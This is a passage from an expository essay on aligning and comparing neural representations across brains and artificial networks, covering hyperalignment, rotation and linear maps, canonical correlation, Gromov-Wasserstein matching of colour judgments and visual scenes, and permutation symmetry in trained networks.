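Because the tables list stimuli and not neurons, they can be used to compare quite different kinds of recordings. *Representational maps in the brain* describes a comparison of people and monkeys that had looked at the same pictures. The human data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in each voxel as an indirect sign of neural activity, and the monkey data came from single neurons. The method is still in regular use. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* applies it to eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes, to find the parts of the cortex where their geometries agree.

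However, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) point out in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* that a single correlation score mostly reflects the few dimensions along which patterns vary most. In one participant, the variance along the *k*th dimension fell roughly as *k*^−1.6. At that rate, the first ten of 10,000 dimensions would contain about 82 per cent of the variance, so two brains could get a high score while differing along almost all the other dimensions.

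### Fitting a rotation

To translate patterns instead of just comparing distances, researchers often look for the rotation *R* that brings one brain's patterns as close as possible to the other's. It minimises

Σᵢ ‖*R***a**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ‖², subject to *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*

The condition on the right allows *R* to rotate and reflect the patterns but not to stretch them, so all distances and angles within A stay the same. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. We add the products **b**ᵢ**a**ᵢᵀ to get a matrix *E*. Any matrix can be split into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, *E* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ (where the rotations may include reflections). Leaving out the stretch Σ gives the solution, *R* = *UV*ᵀ.

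For A and B, the rows of *E* are (−0.48, −1.36) and (1.64, 0.48), and the rows of *R* are (0, −1) and (1, 0). *R* is the quarter turn we used to construct B.

We could also allow any linear map *M*, which predicts each of B's neurons as a weighted sum of A's, with any weights. With 100 neurons in each animal, a linear map has 10,000 adjustable numbers and a rotation has the equivalent of 4,950. The extra freedom makes it easy to find a good fit even when the two codes are unrelated. With two neurons, for example, some linear map will turn A's patterns for odours 1 and 3 into any two patterns, including random ones.

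The remedy is to test the transformation on stimuli that were not used to fit it. If we fit a linear map to odours 1 and 3 only, it predicts that B's pattern for odour 2 will be 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (−1, 0), or (−0.6, 0.8), which is correct. If B's patterns were unrelated to A's, the map would fit odours 1 and 3 just as well, but its prediction for odour 2 would be no better than a guess. The best linear map always fits the original stimuli at least as well as the best rotation, because every rotation is a linear map. But it can easily do worse on new stimuli, because some of its extra freedom will have gone into fitting noise.

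### Twenty-one people watch a film

In *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) used rotations to align the brain activity of 21 people who had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in an fMRI scanner. They studied 1,000 voxels in each person's ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that helps us recognise faces and objects.

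With so many brains, it isn't obvious which one to translate the others into. Haxby and colleagues rotated the second person's patterns to fit the first person's, then the third person's to fit the average of the first two, and so on. They then went through everyone again, rotating each person's patterns to fit the group average. They called the method hyperalignment. As Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) put it in *Hyperalignment*, a review of this work, the aim is to find a rotation *R*ᵢ for each person's data *B*ᵢ that minimises

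Σᵢ ‖*B*ᵢ*R*ᵢ − *M*‖

where *M* is the average of everyone's rotated data.

To test the method, they fitted the rotations to one half of the film and used the other half for decoding. A program compared one person's response to an 18-second segment with everyone else's average responses to identify the segment from among more than 1,000 others. In two further experiments, 10 of the viewers looked at still pictures of seven kinds of face and object, and the other 11 looked at pictures of six animal species. Both experiments used the rotations from the film. The table compares hyperalignment with the usual method, which matches voxels by their position in a standard brain atlas.

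| What the program had to identify | Chance | Trained on other people, matched by anatomy | Trained on other people, hyperaligned | Trained on the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segment | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | – |
| Type of face or object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

After hyperalignment, a decoder trained on other people's brain activity did as well as one trained on the person's own. Schneidman and colleagues' common codebook for the H1 neuron did less well, but they had not fitted a translation for each fly. The hyperalignment decoder tended to confuse similar categories. It mixed up male and female faces but could distinguish monkey faces from dog faces, and it mostly confused insects with other insects and birds with other birds.

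The anatomical results are well above chance, so some of the code is in the same place in everyone. Broad distinctions, such as faces versus houses, have a fairly consistent layout in this part of the brain, but finer ones do not. Anatomical matching works less well for finger movements. *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* reports that a decoder trained on other people was right 46.0 per cent of the time after anatomical matching and 88.8 per cent after hyperalignment, compared with 94.7 per cent for a decoder trained on the same person.

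The choice of stimuli also matters. The rotations that Haxby and colleagues fitted to the still pictures worked for those pictures but not for the film, presumably because the pictures varied along too few dimensions. If A and B each had a third and fourth neuron that none of our three odours affected, we couldn't use the odours to work out how to translate those neurons.

Gauthaman and colleagues used a much larger set of pictures to find out how many dimensions people share. They fitted rotations to align people's responses to some natural scenes, then tested those rotations on responses to other scenes. The agreement between people extended well beyond the first few dimensions, and the number of pictures that everyone had seen limited how far the team could trace it.

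The 2020 review concludes from such results that brains share information content, and that what any particular voxel responds to is secondary. This conclusion depends partly on the review's definition of information as the relations among patterns, which any rotation preserves. But the experiments also found that a rotation fitted to each person's responses to one set of stimuli works for other stimuli, which would not happen unless those relations were already similar across people.

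### Electrodes in 19 patients

fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which are slow, and it blurs fine detail. In *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex*, Lipman, Grossman and colleagues (2025) instead used electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. Of 68 patients, 19 had at least four contacts (recording sites) that were in higher visual areas and responded clearly to pictures. The reported total of 244 contacts includes only 140 different ones, because 14 patients did two of the three versions of the task and their contacts were counted once for each version.

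The patients saw faces, houses, tools and other pictures for a quarter or half of a second each, and most had to press a button when a picture appeared twice in a row. A contact's response was the strength of its fast electrical fluctuations shortly after the picture appeared, which reflects how much the nearby neurons are firing. Lipman and colleagues then compared three hypotheses about any two patients:

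- **Same pattern.** Once we know which contact in one brain goes with which in the other, **a**ᵢ and **b**ᵢ point in the same direction for every picture.
- **Same up to rotation.** There is a single rotation *R* such that *R***a**ᵢ ≈ **b**ᵢ for every picture.
- **Same up to a linear map.** There is a single matrix *M* such that *M***a**ᵢ ≈ **b**ᵢ for every picture.

The surgeons had placed the electrodes differently in each patient, so the first hypothesis requires a way to pair contacts across patients. Contacts that were closer together on a standard brain tended to respond more alike, but the correlation between distance and similarity was only −0.27, so Lipman and colleagues used a program that found the pairing with the most similar responses. They fitted the rotation and the linear map on about two-thirds of the pictures, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 100 different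 splits.

The linear map necessarily did best on the pictures used for fitting. On the held-out pictures, the rotation clearly outperformed the same-pattern hypothesis in all 12 image categories. Patients' patterns resembled each other weakly without any rotation. Pairing the contacts at random weakened this resemblance further but hardly affected the results for rotations.

The rotation's advantage over the linear map was much smaller. It did better in nine of the 12 categories, with a *p*-value of 0.05. If the two were equally good, one or the other would do better in at least nine of the 12 about 15 per cent of the time. The reported *p*-value is lower, presumably because the test also accounted for the size of the differences.

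Each category also contained only six to ten pictures, which leaves about four to seven for fitting, and the patients had an average of about seven contacts. With as many contacts as pictures, a linear map can usually fit the pictures perfectly whatever the responses are, so its poorer performance on new pictures may reflect the shortage of data rather than how the two brains are related. Lipman and colleagues tried to rule this out with simulations in which they knew the true relation, and they identified the correct hypothesis with every number of contacts and pictures they used. The simulations make this explanation less likely, but two real brains might be related by something between a rotation and an unrestricted linear map.

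The evidence favoring the rotation hypothesis over the same-pattern hypothesis is stronger, though not quite as strong as the *p*-values suggest, some of which are below 0.001. The 13 patients in the first version of the task supplied 156 "pairs" because each pair was counted in both directions, so one unusual patient would have affected 24 of them.

A more basic problem is that each contact is one to three millimetres wide and pools the activity of many neurons. If two people had exactly the same code, neuron for neuron, but their electrodes were a few millimetres apart, each contact would mix the neurons in different proportions. The patterns across contacts would then differ even though the underlying patterns did not. Pairing the contacts by their responses helps but can't undo the mixing. So the experiment is good evidence that people's geometries are similar at this scale, but weaker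 evidence that their individual neurons respond differently.

Lipman and colleagues propose that people's shared perceptions consist of these relations. Others could test this by checking whether people who see things differently have different geometries. For example, the geometry of colours in someone who is totally colour-blind should not match that in someone with normal vision. Many people also find it hard to tell apart faces of a race they rarely encounter, and their geometry for those faces should differ from that of people who see such faces every day.

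### How much freedom does a translation need?

Lipman and colleagues chose three kinds of transformation in advance. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose the more general approach of finding the strictest set of functions that still translates neural activity between members of a species as accurately as possible. They call this the inter-animal transform class. The set has to be strict because a very flexible function might translate even between completely different brain areas, so a successful translation would tell us little.

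They measured this with a score that compares two averages. For a given area in a given animal, *a* is its average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and *b* is its average dissimilarity to other areas. The score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*)

It is close to 1 if an area looks much the same in every animal and different from the areas around it.

Thobani and colleagues compared several methods of predicting each mouse's neural responses from the other mice's neurons, using recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice that had seen 118 visual stimuli. Matching individual neurons gave the worst predictions. Linear maps were considerably better, and linear maps that also allowed for the way a neuron turns its input into spikes were better still. Matching individual neurons also gave a lower score for distinguishing brain areas, because it failed to identify the same area in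 different animals.

The conversion into spikes could make a linear map work in only one direction. Suppose that B's neurons could not fire below their baseline. B's patterns for the three odours would then be (0, 1), (0, 0.8) and (0, 0). A linear map could still turn A's patterns into B's, but not B's into A's, because B's patterns would lie on a single line and A's do not. Real neurons rarely cut off so sharply, so researchers can approximately reverse the conversion in one animal, apply a linear map, and then redo the conversion for the other. In simulated networks, Thobani and colleagues found that the inputs to corresponding units were close to linearly related even where the outputs were not.

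In human fMRI responses to 1,000 pictures, ordinary linear maps did best and allowing for the conversion did not help, perhaps because a voxel averages over too many neurons. This result can be reconciled with Lipman and colleagues' slight preference for rotations, because Thobani and colleagues had far more pictures and used ridge regression, which penalises large weights in a linear map to reduce overfitting. According to the 2020 review of hyperalignment, methods that mostly preserve geometry tend to work better on new data than methods that do not, but relaxing that requirement slightly improves the results.

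The activity of two brains seems to be related by something close to a rotation, and some rotations are more likely than others. Thobani and colleagues cite evidence that individual units in separate networks, and probably individual neurons in separate brains, respond more alike than they would if an arbitrary rotation had mixed them. They suggest that the true class of maps is stricter than all linear maps but more flexible than matching neurons one to one.

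### Monkeys and mice that make the same movement

Alignment also works when researchers match activity patterns by what the animals do instead of what they see. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, studied the motor cortex of three monkeys that moved a handle from the centre of a workspace to one of eight targets. They reduced each recording to the ten dimensions along which activity varied most, which accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance. They then used canonical correlation analysis to compare how activity changed over time in different monkeys.

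This method gives each animal its own set of weights. If **a**(*t*) and **b**(*t*) are the two animals' patterns at time *t*, it finds the weights **u** and **v** that maximise

corr(**u**·**a**(*t*), **v**·**b**(*t*))

It then finds a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, that are as closely correlated with each other as possible, and so on. The result is a list of correlations from highest to lowest.

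Canonical correlation analysis is even more flexible than fitting a rotation, because it can stretch both sets of patterns. With A and B's three odours, it gives two correlations of exactly 1, but it would do so for almost any two animals with two neurons and three odours. Measured from their average, a neuron's three responses can vary in only two independent ways, so weighted sums of two neurons can reproduce any such set of three. This was less of a problem for Safaie and colleagues, because each comparison between monkeys used about 1,800 time points for only ten dimensions. But neural activity changes smoothly, so successive time points are not independent, and the researchers still needed controls.

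The correlations between monkeys were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from a single monkey. They were much higher than in the controls, which included randomly chosen periods of the recordings and artificial data that had the same general statistics as the real data but was otherwise random. Fitting rotations instead of using canonical correlation analysis gave similar results. Perhaps most convincingly, neural activity was more alike in two monkeys doing the same task than in one monkey doing two different but related tasks.

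Safaie and colleagues then trained a decoder to predict one monkey's hand movements and applied it to another monkey. After alignment, it was almost as accurate as a decoder trained on the second monkey, and without alignment it did far worse. The result hardly changed when they used separate trials for aligning the animals, training the decoder and testing it.

The eight targets form a simple circle, which might make the patterns easy to align. So the team also used a task in which monkeys reached to a series of random positions, and matched as many as 29 types of reach between animals. The alignment worked even with only about 20 neurons. It also worked for the period when a monkey knew its target but had not yet moved. A decoder trained on one monkey could predict where another was about to reach, so the agreement can't come entirely from sensations in the moving arm.

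In four mice that reached for and pulled a joystick, correlations between animals were lower. The mice's movements were also less consistent, and across both species, animals that moved more alike had more similar neural activity. The team found similar agreement in the mice's striatum, a deep brain region that, unlike the motor cortex, has no direct connection to the spinal cord.

To test whether similar movements alone could explain these similarities, Safaie and colleagues trained artificial networks to reproduce the monkeys' reaches, and penalised some of them if their activity correlated with that of a network trained earlier. The penalised networks made nearly the same movements with less similar activity, so similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar activity. The team suggests that activity is similar across monkeys because their genes give their brains a common organisation.

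The simulation only partly supports this reasonable suggestion. The networks' activity became less similar only because the researchers penalised similarity, and stronger penalties made it less similar still. Without a penalty, networks that began with different random connections agreed more closely. They had the same number of units and learned in the same way, which we might compare to a common biological inheritance, but no evolutionary history had shaped their wiring. A common task and way of learning may therefore be enough to produce much of the agreement.

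### Rats on a track, and 139 mice

Canonical correlation analysis compares activity at matched moments, so it can miss differences in how activity would change from a given point. *MARBLE* (Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues, 2025) represents these changes, or local flows, directly. It takes each pattern of activity together with the direction in which nearby patterns are changing, and trains a network to place similar flows close together in a common space. When the researchers varied the strength of the input to simulated networks doing a memory task, MARBLE detected gradual changes in the flow that canonical correlation analysis missed.

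They also applied it to recordings from the hippocampus of rats that ran back and forth along a straight track. Without using the rats' positions, the method arranged the patterns of neural activity along a curve that followed each rat's position and direction. The team then fitted a linear map from one rat's curve to another's. The match between rats was closer than with CEBRA, an existing method, when CEBRA used only time, but less close than when CEBRA also used each rat's position and direction.

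A method that uses position to arrange each rat's patterns builds in some agreement between rats. With MARBLE, the agreement has to come from the neural activity, so its slightly lower figure may be better evidence that two rats represent the track in a similar way. A straight track is an easy case, though, because any code that keeps neighbouring positions together will form something like a curve.

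Researchers do not yet have a decoder that works across many brain areas and tasks. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard test using recordings from 276 brain regions in 139 mice that had all learned the same visual task. Researchers train a model on 126 of the mice and test it on the other 13. Models trained on many mice predicted better than models trained on a single session, but no method did well at all three tests, which were decoding behaviour, predicting neural activity and identifying brain regions. Even then, the researchers had adjusted the models to each new mouse using the first part of its session before testing them on the last part.

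### What a good alignment leaves open

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which patterns to pair. They knew that two people were watching the same scene, or that two monkeys were reaching for the same target. But patterns with different content can also align. If we pair animal A's response to each odour with animal C's response to the corresponding sound, the fit is perfect, and a rotation fitted to two of the pairs correctly predicts the third. Testing on held-out stimuli protects against overfitting, but it can't show that two patterns have the same content, because we assumed that when we paired them.

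A wrong pairing can also predict well. Suppose we mistakenly pair A's odour 1 with B's odour 3, and A's odour 3 with B's odour 1. The best transformation is now a reflection, which predicts (−0.8, 0.6) for odour 2. The cosine between this prediction and B's real pattern is 0.96. A high score on held-out stimuli is therefore most informative when the researcher also reports how well other pairings score.

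Some versions of hyperalignment do not need the same stimuli. As the 2020 review explains, researchers can match voxels by how their activity rises and falls with activity elsewhere in the brain, even while people rest in the scanner. Aligning people this way with data recorded during a film raised the accuracy of identifying film segments from activity in small areas of cortex from 1.0 to 10.4 per cent. Aligning the responses themselves gave 13.7 per cent. But researchers still have to decide which other parts of the brain correspond across people, usually from anatomy. Matching patterns from their geometry alone, as Churchland proposed, is a harder problem.

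Similar geometry may also come from the stimuli. Two cameras with their pixels wired in different orders would produce different patterns from the same film. A rotation fitted to their outputs from the first half would translate one camera's output into the other's for the second half, although neither camera understands the film. Likewise, in the simplified model of the piriform cortex, two randomly wired brains had nearly the same geometry before either had learned anything. Areas such as the ventral temporal cortex do much more than copy an image, but similarities among the pictures could still produce some of the agreement between people there.

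Alignment also doesn't show that a brain uses the geometry, since the rotation from A to B would fit just as well if B had no working readout. Even within one brain, a good translation between two sets of patterns doesn't mean that a single readout works for both. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* reports recordings from people who pursued prey on a screen. A decoder trained to tell whether the person's own position was on the left or right also worked for the prey being chased, scoring 0.73 where chance was 0.5. For prey not being chased, it scored 0.32, below chance, so activity that went with "left" for the person's own position tended to go with "right" for that prey.

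To test more directly whether B uses the patterns as A does, researchers could translate A's pattern for an odour into a pattern for B's neurons, produce it there with light, and see whether B licks. Researchers have tried something similar with neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their own brain activity while watching a measure of it. According to the 2020 review, one team used hyperalignment to predict, from other people's data, the pattern a stimulus would evoke in people who had never seen it. The team then gave those people that pattern as the target to produce.

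## Matching brains without knowing which pattern goes with which stimulus

A stricter test than alignment is to match the patterns in two brains without knowing which ones go with the same stimulus. We would have to match them using only the distances between patterns within each brain, as Churchland hoped to do with his unlabelled solids. If this works, the relations among patterns carry some information about what each pattern stands for.

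### Pairing by distances alone

The usual method is called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the distance between patterns *i* and *j* in one brain, and *D*′ₖₗ the distance between patterns *k* and *l* in the other. The method looks for a table Γ, in which the entry Γᵢₖ is the share of pattern *i* that goes to pattern *k*. The best table minimises

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. In other words, it is costly to pair *i* with *k* and *j* with *l* unless *i* and *j* are about as far apart as *k* and *l*. We can think of the patterns as equal piles of sand that we have to move from one set of places to another. Every pattern must give out and receive the same total, which prevents the method from pairing everything with one convenient item. The formula doesn't mention stimuli at all.

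The cosines between patterns are 0.8, 0.6 and 0 in both A and B, so if we measure distance as 1 minus the cosine, the distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 1. There are six ways to pair three odours with three odours. We score each pairing by adding up the squared differences over the three distances. The correct pairing gives a total of 0, exchanging odours 1 and 3 gives 0.08, and the other four pairings give between 0.72 and 1.28. Only the correct pairing matches the distances perfectly, but the exchange comes close. If noise changed B's two smaller distances from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.31 and 0.29, the exchange would have a lower total than the correct pairing.

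With 93 items there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one pairings, too many to check. A computer starts from many random matching tables, improves each one step by step, and keeps the result with the smallest mismatch between the two structures. The search can get stuck on a poor answer, so a failed match doesn't always mean the structures are different.

### Inverted colours

If the similarities are symmetrical, no amount of computing can determine the correct match. Suppose two people rate how alike colours look on a scale from 0 to 1. Both give orange and red 0.8, orange and yellow 0.8, and red and yellow 0. Orange can only match orange, but one person's red could match the other's red or yellow, because swapping red and yellow changes none of the three numbers.

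In the seventeenth century, John Locke raised a broader version of this problem when he asked whether a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another, although both use the same colour words. Suppose your experiences of red and yellow are swapped relative to mine. If orange is equally similar to both, you will give the same similarity ratings as I do, and comparing our ratings won't reveal the swap. But if I find orange closer to red than to yellow, you will find it closer to yellow, and the best match will pair my red with your yellow. So the method can detect swapped colours, as long as the similarities between colours are uneven enough.

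Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, looked for such exchanges using people's judgments rather than brain recordings. In an online experiment, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with colour blindness, mostly red-green, rated how different two briefly shown colours looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 possible pairs, but no participant rated more than 162. The team therefore combined the ratings of 128 people at a time, estimated the distances among the colours for each group, and matched one group's colours to another's without using the colours' names. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups.

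| Groups compared | Colours matched correctly | Correct colour among the top five | Correlation between distances, in one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% | – |

Most errors within a population were near misses, since the right colour was nearly always among the five best candidates. Between the two populations the match almost completely failed, although their structures had a correlation of 0.66, which many researchers would have called similar. Kawakita and colleagues suggest that a local difference caused the failure, since reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for others. In their simulations, some pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7 matched nearly perfectly, while others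 matched only at chance level. The colour-blind participants also used a slightly different rating scale, from −4 to +4 with no zero instead of 0 to 7, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large failure.

The results show much less about whether any two people see alike. If one person in ten had reds and greens exchanged, two random groups of 128 would each contain about 13 such people, so the groups' averages would still match. The colour-blind groups matched each other slightly better than the typical groups did, even though colour blindness varies in degree from person to person. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, and they present their work mainly as a method for doing this.

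Even a perfect match between two people would leave part of Locke's question open. Kawakita and colleagues regard matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. A large language model's colour similarities can also match those of people with typical vision, and they don't take this as evidence that the model sees colours. A New Scientist report, quoted in IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, went further and called the research "the strongest evidence yet" for shared experiences of colour. On a structuralist view of experience, a perfect match of all the relations between experiences would settle the matter, but ratings of how different 93 colour patches look cover only a few of those relations.

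### Visual scenes in mice and people

In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations* (2025), Takeda, Abe and colleagues applied the same method to electrode recordings from mice that had seen 118 natural scenes and fMRI data from people who had seen 515. Results from single animals and people were unreliable, so the team averaged the distances over groups of 16 mice or four people. They then matched each brain area in one group with the same area in another. The table gives the average over ten random divisions into groups.

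| Species | Brain area | Scenes matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse (chance 0.85%) | Primary visual cortex | 93.6% |
| | Anteromedial visual area | 100% |
| | Anterolateral visual area | 90.2% |
| | Posteromedial visual area | 88.9% |
| | Rostrolateral visual area | 71.1% |
| | Lateral visual area | 47.4% |
| | Visual part of the thalamus | 2.8% |
| | Hippocampus (CA1) | 0.8% |
| Human (chance 0.2%) | V1 and V2, early visual areas | 21% and 20% |
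| | V3, the next visual area | 7.2% |
| | Ventral temporal cortex, back and front | 11% each |
| | Two areas that respond to places (OPA and PPA) | 4.8% and 6.2% |
| | Retrosplenial cortex and medial temporal lobe | 0.5% each |

Matching rates were lower for people than for mice, but the human test was harder. Each scene had 514 possible wrong matches instead of 117, fMRI is noisier than electrodes, and the human averages covered fewer individuals. In primary visual cortex (V1 in people), matching accuracy was more than 100 times chance in both species.

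Many of the errors in the human data paired related things, such as a dining table with a chair. Matching based on the ventral temporal cortex found a scene of the right general category 41 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for V1 and 18.7 per cent for guessing. Matching based on V1 found the exact scene more often. This would make sense if relations between patterns in V1 depend more on the details of an image, and those in the ventral temporal cortex depend more on what kind of thing it shows.

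Matching was close to chance in the thalamus, which passes signals from the eye to the cortex, although the distances in different groups had a correlation of about 0.4. The thalamus should have matched well if brains agree only because they receive the same images, as two cameras would. Takeda and colleagues don't know why the cortex is so much more consistent. The cortex may transform the signals in a similar way in every mouse, but noisier or sparser recordings from the thalamus could also have caused the difference.

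Different areas often failed to match each other. Scenes in the mouse's primary visual cortex matched those in other areas only 0 to 3 per cent of the time, even where the correlation between distances was moderate (0.53 in one case). The anterolateral and anteromedial areas matched on 89.4 per cent of scenes. If a pattern's relations determine its content, then one photograph has different contents in different parts of the same visual system. That is reasonable if one area encodes edges and another encodes objects, but it means we need to say which brain area we mean when we describe a scene's relations.

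### Predicting a colour from other people's brains

Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture*, aligned people's brains using a known stimulus that had no colour. As Dolan (2025) explains in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, 15 people lay in an fMRI scanner while a black-and-white checkerboard moved across their field of view. Their responses showed which voxels in each brain respond to which part of the visual field, and the researchers used only these data to map everyone's responses into a common space. The same people also looked at expanding rings that were red, green or yellow, and either bright or dim.

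The researchers trained a decoder on the colour responses of all the participants but one, and used it to predict which colour the remaining person was seeing. Guessing among the three colours would be right a third of the time. The decoder did significantly better, though its accuracy was not necessarily high. According to Puiu (2025), in *Does My Red Look Like Your Red?*, it worked in five visual areas, including V1 and the later areas hV4 and LO1.

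This is stronger evidence of a common code than matching geometry would be. Suppose that in one brain area, yellow mostly activates the voxels for the centre of vision and red mostly activates those for the edges. We could use the checkerboard to find these voxels in a new person and predict their response to yellow without having shown them any colours. If that person had the opposite arrangement, the distance between their patterns for red and yellow would still be the same as everyone else's, and a rotation fitted to their colour responses would map them perfectly onto other people's. But a decoder that relied on the checkerboard would label every red ring yellow. Bannert and Bartels's decoder could succeed only if colours had a similar layout in different people.

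A rough mapping from activity patterns to colours can therefore carry over from one human brain to another, so these patterns have some of the fixed meaning that is missing in randomly wired areas. However, each brain area needs its own mapping. Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?* mentions one area that favours yellow at the centre of vision and red further out, but other areas have different biases. The same spatial pattern of activity could therefore correspond to different colours in two areas of the same brain.

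The common layout probably doesn't come from the retina alone. The cone cells we need for colour vision crowd together at the centre of the retina, but a purely retinal cause should give every brain area much the same bias, and the areas differed. Bartels and Bannert suspect some functional or evolutionary pressure but don't yet know what it is, according to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*. Jenny Bosten, a colour-vision scientist who was not involved, told reporters that the biases don't fit well with current theories of how these areas process colour. The study left out blue, and fMRI can't show how individual neurons encode colour. Bannert does not claim that one person's red looks the same as another's.

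### Reading a neuron from its relations to other neurons

We can ask the same question about single neurons instead of whole patterns. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, their preferred orientation. Researchers normally find this angle by showing the animal stripes. Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, tried to find it using only a table of how similarly the neurons had responded to a film.

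The main data came from one mouse. Lässig trained a network on tables for samples of 512 neurons from one half of the recorded cells, together with the neurons' preferred orientations, and tested it on tables for the other half. Its average error was 25 degrees. Random guesses would be off by 45 degrees on average, and always giving the same best answer would be off by 41. The network correctly identified whether a neuron preferred orientations closer to horizontal or to vertical 79 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. It did hardly better than chance for neurons that preferred diagonal edges.

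It is surprising that this works, because orientations form a circle. All the way round, neurons with neighbouring preferences respond alike and those with perpendicular preferences respond differently. If the pattern were exactly the same at every angle, we could rotate or reflect the whole circle without changing any of the similarities, just as we could exchange red and yellow earlier. Lässig sorted the neurons into eight classes of orientation and tried all 40,320 ways of labelling them. The correct labelling fitted the real similarities best. When Lässig replaced these similarities with a perfectly symmetrical version, 16 labellings fitted equally well (eight rotations, each with or without a reflection). We would then know which classes were neighbours, but each class could still be at any of the eight angles.

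So the absolute angles must come from some asymmetry. Lässig's best candidate is an irregularity in the primary visual cortex, where neurons that prefer the most common orientation respond more like one another than neurons that share a different preference do. In a simulation, adding only this irregularity to a symmetrical population was enough to recover the angles in all 15 runs. But the simulation was much easier to decode than the real cortex, and Lässig could not remove the irregularity from the real data without revealing the correct angles, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

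The network needed labelled neurons to learn from, and for most of the study these came from the same mouse. The results therefore show that the relations between neurons contain the information, but not that someone could decode it without labels. A better test of shared meaning is whether a network trained on some mice works on others. Lässig tried this with 33 mice that had all seen the same moving stripes. When each table contained neurons from a single new mouse, the average error was 43 degrees, about as bad as always giving the best single answer. When each table mixed neurons from several new mice, the error fell to between 35 and 38 degrees. But researchers can calculate the similarity between neurons in different mice only because the mice saw the same stripes at known times, so the mixed tables still depend on some knowledge of the stimuli.

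Lässig attributes the failure with single mice to having too few different neurons from each one. Results from the original mouse give this some support: tables drawn from a single recording session of about 1,000 neurons gave errors of 31 to 32 degrees. The test is therefore worth repeating with larger recordings. So far, nobody has shown that the relations inside one mouse's brain are enough to read its neurons' orientations with a key from other mice.

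### How much do relations leave undecided?

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposed measuring the ambiguity of a representation *R* as *H*(*I*|*R*), the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation *I* once we know *R*. The ambiguity is zero for A and B's odours, because the distances allow only one pairing. In the example with red, orange and yellow, it is zero for orange and one bit for red, which has two equally good partners. For a class of neurons on the perfectly symmetrical circle, it is log₂ 8, or three bits, the same as if we had never seen the similarities.

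To test the measure, Lässig trained small artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output units, one per digit, and the task was to identify each unit's digit from the similarities among the units' incoming connections. The method compared a network's similarities with an average from five labelled networks, trying all 3,628,800 possible orders of the units.

It identified 38 per cent of the units in networks trained in the ordinary way, where chance was 10 per cent, and all the units in networks trained with dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one. The two kinds of network were about equally good at recognising digits, so performance is a poor guide to how well a system's units can be identified from its internal relations. A causal or functional theory would assign digits to the output units equally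 well in both kinds.

The number of units made a large difference to accuracy. With only two, the method did no better than chance, because two units have only one similarity between them and swapping them leaves it unchanged. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig included more units. This supports Churchland's hunch that symmetrical shapes will be rare in large networks, though the circle of orientations shows that a large network can still have a symmetrical shape when the thing it encodes is symmetrical.

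The perfect score also depends on the decoder having a labelled reference and only ten digits to choose from. Someone who didn't know that the network was about digits would face a much harder problem, like having animal C's three patterns and needing to decide whether they stand for smells or sounds. Lässig found that a decoder could use the similarities to distinguish networks that had learned digits from those that had learned pictures of clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy for networks trained with dropout, and suggests that a decoder trained on enough kinds of network might need no such background knowledge. But somebody would still have had to label the subject matter of the networks it was trained on. Finding that a new network's relations are typical of networks about digits would be useful evidence of what it represents. A theory of meaning would also have to explain what made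 the labelled networks about digits.

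## Comparisons between separately trained artificial networks

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and train it again with one thing changed, such as the data, the number of units, or the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They can't repeat an animal's development with that much control, so artificial networks offer the cleanest test of how much two codes differ when almost everything else is the same.

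### Why two networks can compute the same thing differently

Suppose network P takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and has two hidden units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − *y*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *y* − *x*)

Its output is 2*h*₁ + *h*₂. For the input (3, 1), the hidden pattern is (2, 0) and the output is 4. For (1, 3), the pattern is (0, 2) and the output is 2.

Network Q has the same two units in the opposite order, with their output weights swapped to match. For (3, 1), its pattern is (0, 2) and its output is 4. In Q, the pattern (0, 2) means that the first number is larger, but in P it means that the second is larger. P and Q give the same output for every input, so no performance test could reveal this "gift" case. Training favours neither order, so the order depends on the random starting weights. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a thousand have more than 10²⁵⁶⁷.

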